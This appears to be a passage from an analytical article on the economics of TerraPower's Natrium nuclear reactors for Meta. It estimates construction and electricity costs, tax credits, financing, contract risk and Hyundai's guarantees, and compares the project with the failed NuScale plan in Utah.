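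The $4 billion figure is also out of date. In April 2026, Levesque told WyoFile (2026) that the cost of steel and construction labour had "changed a lot", but would not give a new total. Shenk was still quoting $4 billion in June. Consumer prices have risen by about a fifth since 2021. That alone would raise the figure to $4.8 billion, and construction costs have generally risen faster.

Dividing each estimate by the plant's steady output makes them easier to compare.

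| Project | Estimate | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later Natrium plants, 2020 estimate | $1 billion | 345 MW | $2,900 |
| TerraPower and Oklo reactors for Meta, 2026 estimate | More than $14 billion | 1,890 MW | $7,400 |
| Kemmerer, 2021 estimate | $4 billion | 345 MW | $11,600 |
| Kemmerer, adjusted for general inflation | $4.8 billion | 345 MW | $13,900 |
| X-energy in Texas, 2023 estimate | $4.75–5.75 billion | 320 MW | $14,800–18,000 |
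| Vogtle 3 and 4, actual cost | $36 billion | 2,234 MW | $16,100 |

The $7,400 per kilowatt comes from BloombergNEF's estimate, which Bloomberg reported in January, that the TerraPower and Oklo reactors would cost more than $14 billion. It is a minimum, and it averages two very different designs. If TerraPower's 690 MW cost as much per kilowatt as Kemmerer's 2021 estimate, they would cost $8 billion. That would leave $6 billion for Oklo's 1,200 MW, or $5,000 per kilowatt, and Oklo, like TerraPower, has never built a commercial reactor. The average is therefore optimistic for Natrium, but possible if later units are much cheaper than Kemmerer.

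Recent experience with small reactors suggests the opposite. Canary Media's *Leading small modular nuclear reactor will be late and over budget* reported that Ontario's first small reactor would miss both its 2030 date and its budget of C$7.7 billion (about US$5.5 billion). That budget covers a 300 MW unit and equipment that three later units will share. GE Hitachi, TerraPower's partner on Natrium, designed the reactor, which uses ordinary water cooling and more familiar fuel than Natrium.

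### From construction cost to the price of electricity

An owner has to recover the construction cost from the electricity the plant sells. Running at 90% of their steady output, Meta's first two units would produce about 5.44 million MWh a year:

690 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 = 5,440,000 MWh

Suppose the owner repays the whole cost in equal yearly payments over 30 years. With r as the yearly rate of return, each payment is:

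construction cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−30)

At a rate of 8%, the annual payment is about 8.9% of the construction cost. At $7,400 per kilowatt, the two reactors would cost $5.1 billion, so the payment would be $454 million a year, or $83 per megawatt-hour. The table shows the payment for other costs and rates.

| Construction cost | Cost of the pair | Per MWh at 5% | Per MWh at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
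| $7,400 per kilowatt | $5.1 billion | $61 | $83 |
| $11,600 per kilowatt | $8.0 billion | $96 | $131 |
| $13,900 per kilowatt | $9.6 billion | $115 | $157 |

The rate combines the interest that lenders charge with the profit that shareholders expect. A rate of 5% would suit a project with government loans or a very safe customer. For a private company building a new design, 8% is more realistic, and early investors may want much more. The rate matters almost as much as the construction cost. Power from a plant built for $11,600 per kilowatt at a 5% rate costs only $13 more than power from one built for $7,400 per kilowatt at 8%.

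The table assumes that the reactors run at a high capacity factor. If they averaged 75%, close to the record of Russia's BN-600, every figure would rise by a fifth, and the $83 would become $100.

It also leaves out several costs, including interest during construction. If spending is spread evenly over 42 months, interest at 8% adds about 15% to the construction cost. Over the ten and a half years that each Vogtle reactor took, it would add more than 50%. HALEU reloads would add about $12–22 per megawatt-hour, before conversion and fabrication. American nuclear plants spend roughly another $25 per megawatt-hour on staff, maintenance and new equipment, and a small plant may spend more because it generates less electricity for each guard and operator.

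Adding 42 months of construction interest, $17 for fuel and $25 for running the plant gives a rough full cost.

| Construction cost and rate | Full cost per MWh | With a 30% tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| $7,400 per kilowatt, 5% | $109 | $89 |
| $7,400 per kilowatt, 8% | $138 | $109 |
| $11,600 per kilowatt, 5% | $146 | $115 |
| $11,600 per kilowatt, 8% | $192 | $147 |

These totals exclude the first core, dismantling the plant, local taxes and transmission. The first core alone could add $8–11 per megawatt-hour at 8%, unless the construction estimates already include it. But BloombergNEF may have counted some construction interest in its $14 billion, which would make the two totals at $7,400 a little too high.

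### Tax credits and federal loans

The tax credit in the last column is already law. In July 2025 Congress cut support for wind and solar power but kept it for nuclear plants that start construction by the end of 2033. The owner can claim 30% of the investment, or 40% at some sites near closed coal mines and coal plants. An owner with no taxable profits can sell the credit to another company for cash.

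The owner could instead choose a credit of about $30 per megawatt-hour for the first ten years. For two reactors, that would bring in about $163 million a year. Discounted at 8%, the ten years of payments would be worth $1.1 billion when the plant opens. The 30% investment credit would be worth $1.5 billion on a $5.1 billion project and $2.4 billion on an $8 billion one, so it is better for an expensive plant.

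Delivering all eight reactors by the end of 2035 would mean starting construction on the last pair by about mid-2032, only 18 months before the full tax credit ends. Plants that start construction in 2034 get three-quarters of the credit, those that start in 2035 get half, and later ones get nothing. A long delay at Kemmerer could therefore both delay the last units and make them more expensive.

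Federal loans are less certain. The largest recent offer is for a different kind of plant from Natrium. Walton (2026), in *DOE offers $17.5B in loans to help build 10 large nuclear reactors*, reported that utilities such as Dominion and Entergy were well placed to benefit. The Energy Department can also lend up to 80% of the cost of projects that use new technology, at rates close to the government's own borrowing rates. TerraPower does not appear to have announced such a loan for any Natrium plant.

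If a loan like that cut the overall rate from 8% to 5%, it would lower the construction part of the price by $22 per megawatt-hour at $7,400 per kilowatt, and by $35 at $11,600. It would also transfer much of the risk to taxpayers, so the department would probably want a firm customer first.

### The prices TerraPower has mentioned

TerraPower has not given a price for Meta's power. The closest figure it has given is for Britain, where it wants to open a plant by 2034 but has not chosen a site. Levesque told Reuters in September that Natrium electricity would cost less than £100 ($135.32) per megawatt-hour there and compete with other low-carbon sources (Twidale, *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034*).

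Levesque's price of $135 should be compared with the middle column of the table above, because an American tax credit would not apply in Britain. Only the cheapest case, at $109, is below that price. The $138 case is slightly above it, and both cases at Kemmerer's 2021 cost are too expensive. Levesque's price is possible only if later plants cost much less to build than the first and can be financed at a low interest rate.

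He set a harder target for the United States in April, when he told WyoFile that Natrium would be "competitive with combined-cycle natural gas plants". Power from a new plant of that kind costs very roughly $80 per megawatt-hour there. With the 30% credit and a 5% rate, a Natrium unit would have to cost about $6,000 per kilowatt, or $2.1 billion, to match that price. That is about half of Kemmerer's 2021 estimate, and it assumes that 5% financing is available.

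### What Meta's commitment does for the finances

Banks rarely lend to a power plant before it has a site, permits, a builder and a buyer. Whoever pays for the work before then loses the money if the site is unsuitable or the NRC refuses a permit. A $100 million loss would equal about 7% of the funding TerraPower has announced since 2022, while Meta would hardly notice it. By funding the early work, Meta takes on a risk that it can bear much more easily than TerraPower can.

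Meta's involvement also gives suppliers a reason to prepare. In May 2026 TerraPower made HD Hyundai's shipbuilding company its strategic manufacturing partner. The two had spent the previous year studying how to manufacture reactor components, what they would cost and how quickly the factory could deliver them, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower and HD Hyundai sign Natrium reactor agreements*. Special machinery is hard to justify for one reactor vessel but might pay for itself over nine. Investors would still want orders, and Meta's rights to six further units do not oblige anyone to order them.

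Lenders care most about who will buy the electricity. Shenk described TerraPower's agreement with Meta as an off-take contract, meaning a contract to buy a plant's output, but Meta commits to much less than that in the published terms.

If the pair of reactors costs $7,400 per kilowatt and the owner needs an 8% return, repaying the construction cost with interest takes about $521 million a year. Fuel and operations take another $228 million. If Meta signs a contract at $140 per megawatt-hour, the plant earns $762 million a year, which covers both expenses, so the lender mainly has to judge whether the reactors will work.

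If Meta instead has only an option to buy at $140, it will buy elsewhere when the market price is $60. The plant then earns $326 million, which leaves $98 million after fuel and operations to cover the $521 million. If the market price is $180, Meta uses its option, and the plant earns $762 million instead of $979 million. The owner is exposed to low prices but cannot gain from prices above $140, which is worse for a lender than having no agreement with Meta.

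A right of first refusal would do less harm, because TerraPower could still sell to someone else at the market price. But another buyer may not want to spend months negotiating a contract that Meta can take over at the end. In either case, TerraPower could borrow more easily if Meta gave up its rights or turned them into a purchase.

### Hyundai's guarantees

TerraPower announced a framework agreement with Hyundai Engineering & Construction on 14 August 2026. The agreement is meant to address the risk that a plant with a signed buyer is never finished, through guarantees of completion, price and performance for up to eight future units.

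Under contracts of this type, the builder usually pays damages for each day the plant is late, covers costs above the agreed price, and pays compensation if the plant produces less than promised. Lenders want these terms because they often lend to a company that owns nothing except the plant. If construction stops, they are left with a claim on a half-built reactor that nobody else wants.

Hyundai's guarantees are so far only planned for later contracts. Hyundai Motor Group said in *Hyundai E&C to Lead the Era of Next-Generation Nuclear Power Commercialization* that Hyundai had secured the right to serve as builder. The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Engineering & Construction to Build Next-Generation Nuclear Plants for US TerraPower* called the deal a basic agreement that gave Hyundai priority. Neither Hyundai nor TerraPower has published a price or said how much Hyundai would pay if it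 missed its targets.

Hyundai would struggle to offer a sensible fixed price yet. The design is unfinished and Kemmerer has just lost its main contractor, so nobody has a full record of what a Natrium plant costs to build. A price set now would include a large margin for unexpected costs, but waiting for Kemmerer's final costs would make Meta's units late.

A guarantee also depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. Westinghouse agreed to bear most of the overruns at Vogtle but went bankrupt in 2017. Its parent company, Toshiba, paid Vogtle's owners about $3.7 billion under its own guarantee. The two reactors cost about $22 billion more than the $14 billion first projected, so Toshiba covered roughly a sixth of the overrun. The owners and their customers paid most of the rest.

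Contracts normally limit what the builder owes and exclude some causes of delay, such as new regulatory requirements or late parts from another supplier. These exclusions could matter for Natrium because the NRC has not approved the final design and HD Hyundai, a separate company from the builder, is making the first reactor vessel. The terms to look for are the cap on what Hyundai would pay and who pays for a design change.

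TerraPower's Korean partnerships may also bring in loans. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower expands cooperation with Korean partners* (2026) reported that the Export-Import Bank of Korea planned to offer loans and guarantees for projects that TerraPower pursues with Korean companies. Export-import banks lend to help their own country's exporters, so placing an order with Hyundai would make a project more likely to qualify. But Gates linked the bank's support to plants in "third-country markets", and the bank has not named any of Meta's units.

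Hyundai's eight units may not be Meta's either. The Investor described them only as units that TerraPower plans to develop after the one in Wyoming. TerraPower also has possible projects in Utah, Kansas, Britain and South Korea, which could account for some of the eight. A construction contract that names a site for Meta would settle the question for the units it covers.

### Whether Meta can keep paying

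Meta can afford the power. At $138 per megawatt-hour, it would pay about $750 million a year for the output of the first two units, less than 0.4% of its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The output of all eight units would cost about $3 billion a year. Meta's disclosed non-cancellable commitments rose by $112 billion between its first-quarter accounts and July 2026, more than eleven times the highest estimate for building the first two units.

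Meta can also justify paying more than other buyers. A large AI data centre costs very roughly $40–50 billion per gigawatt, mostly for computers, so one that uses 690 MW might cost about $30 billion. Paying $138 per megawatt-hour instead of $80 would add $316 million a year, which is about 1% of the data centre's cost and far less than the cost of leaving the computers idle for lack of power.

Whether Meta will want the reactors is harder to predict. A 20-year contract starting in 2032 would last until 2052, and Meta cannot know how much computing it will need by then or how efficient its chips will be. If its AI business disappoints, Meta will still have to pay for the cloud capacity and equipment it has already ordered, so the easiest projects to cut will be those it has not fully committed to, such as Natrium.

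A lender would therefore want Meta itself to guarantee the payments, not only a subsidiary set up to buy power, and to pay a large fee if it ended the agreement early. Meta could go further and finance the reactors directly, perhaps at a rate closer to 5% than 8%, but it showed no wish to do so when it asked for developers who would arrange their own financing.

### How the NuScale project collapsed

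The best-known recent failure was a plan by Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of mostly small town-owned utilities, to build six NuScale reactors in Idaho with a total capacity of 462 MW. The Energy Department had offered up to $1.4 billion for the project. In January 2023 the NRC certified a NuScale design, the first it had certified for a small reactor.

The price rose before construction began. In 2021 the project's estimated cost was $5.3 billion, or about $11,500 per kilowatt, almost the same as the estimate for Kemmerer that year. The towns had a target price of $58 per megawatt-hour. By January 2023 the estimated cost had reached $9.3 billion and the target price had risen to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after subsidies worth about $30 per megawatt-hour. The group blamed higher interest rates and more expensive steel, pipes and copper wire.

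Live in the Future, a blog, calculated that the final estimate of $9.3 billion came to $20,130 per kilowatt. That is higher than the figures for the other projects partly because it included financing and future inflation. But if Kemmerer's estimate rose by the same proportion, it would reach about $7 billion, and TerraPower and its partners would have to pay $5 billion of it.

The towns' contracts let them leave at several points before construction. Each time the price changed, each town council had to decide whether to stay, and every departure left more power for the other towns to buy or for the project to sell to outsiders. The project needed buyers for about 80% of its output to continue but had signed up only about a quarter. In November 2023, NuScale and the towns' group agreed to end the project.

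Meta will face a similar choice when TerraPower offers a firm price for the first two units. If the price is much higher than Meta expected, Meta may be able to withdraw after paying only for the early work. NuScale's example also suggests that neither federal support nor an approved design will keep a buyer in a project that has become too expensive.

The comparison does not hold for the buyers. The towns had to keep household bills low, could not easily absorb a rise of $31 per megawatt-hour, and needed dozens of councils to agree. The same rise would cost Meta about $169 million a year for the two reactors, and Meta could decide on its own to pay it. But Meta could also decide to leave, and TerraPower would then have to find a new buyer for all 690 MW.

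NuScale's first American plant also depended entirely on the Utah towns, whereas TerraPower is building its Kemmerer plant with federal money for a customer other than Meta. If Meta left, Natrium could survive and TerraPower could offer the site to someone else. But the Utah project had a site and a published price when it failed, and Meta's first two units have neither. The towns could see the price rise from one estimate to the next, while outsiders may not learn that Natrium has become too expensive for Meta until Meta fails to sign.
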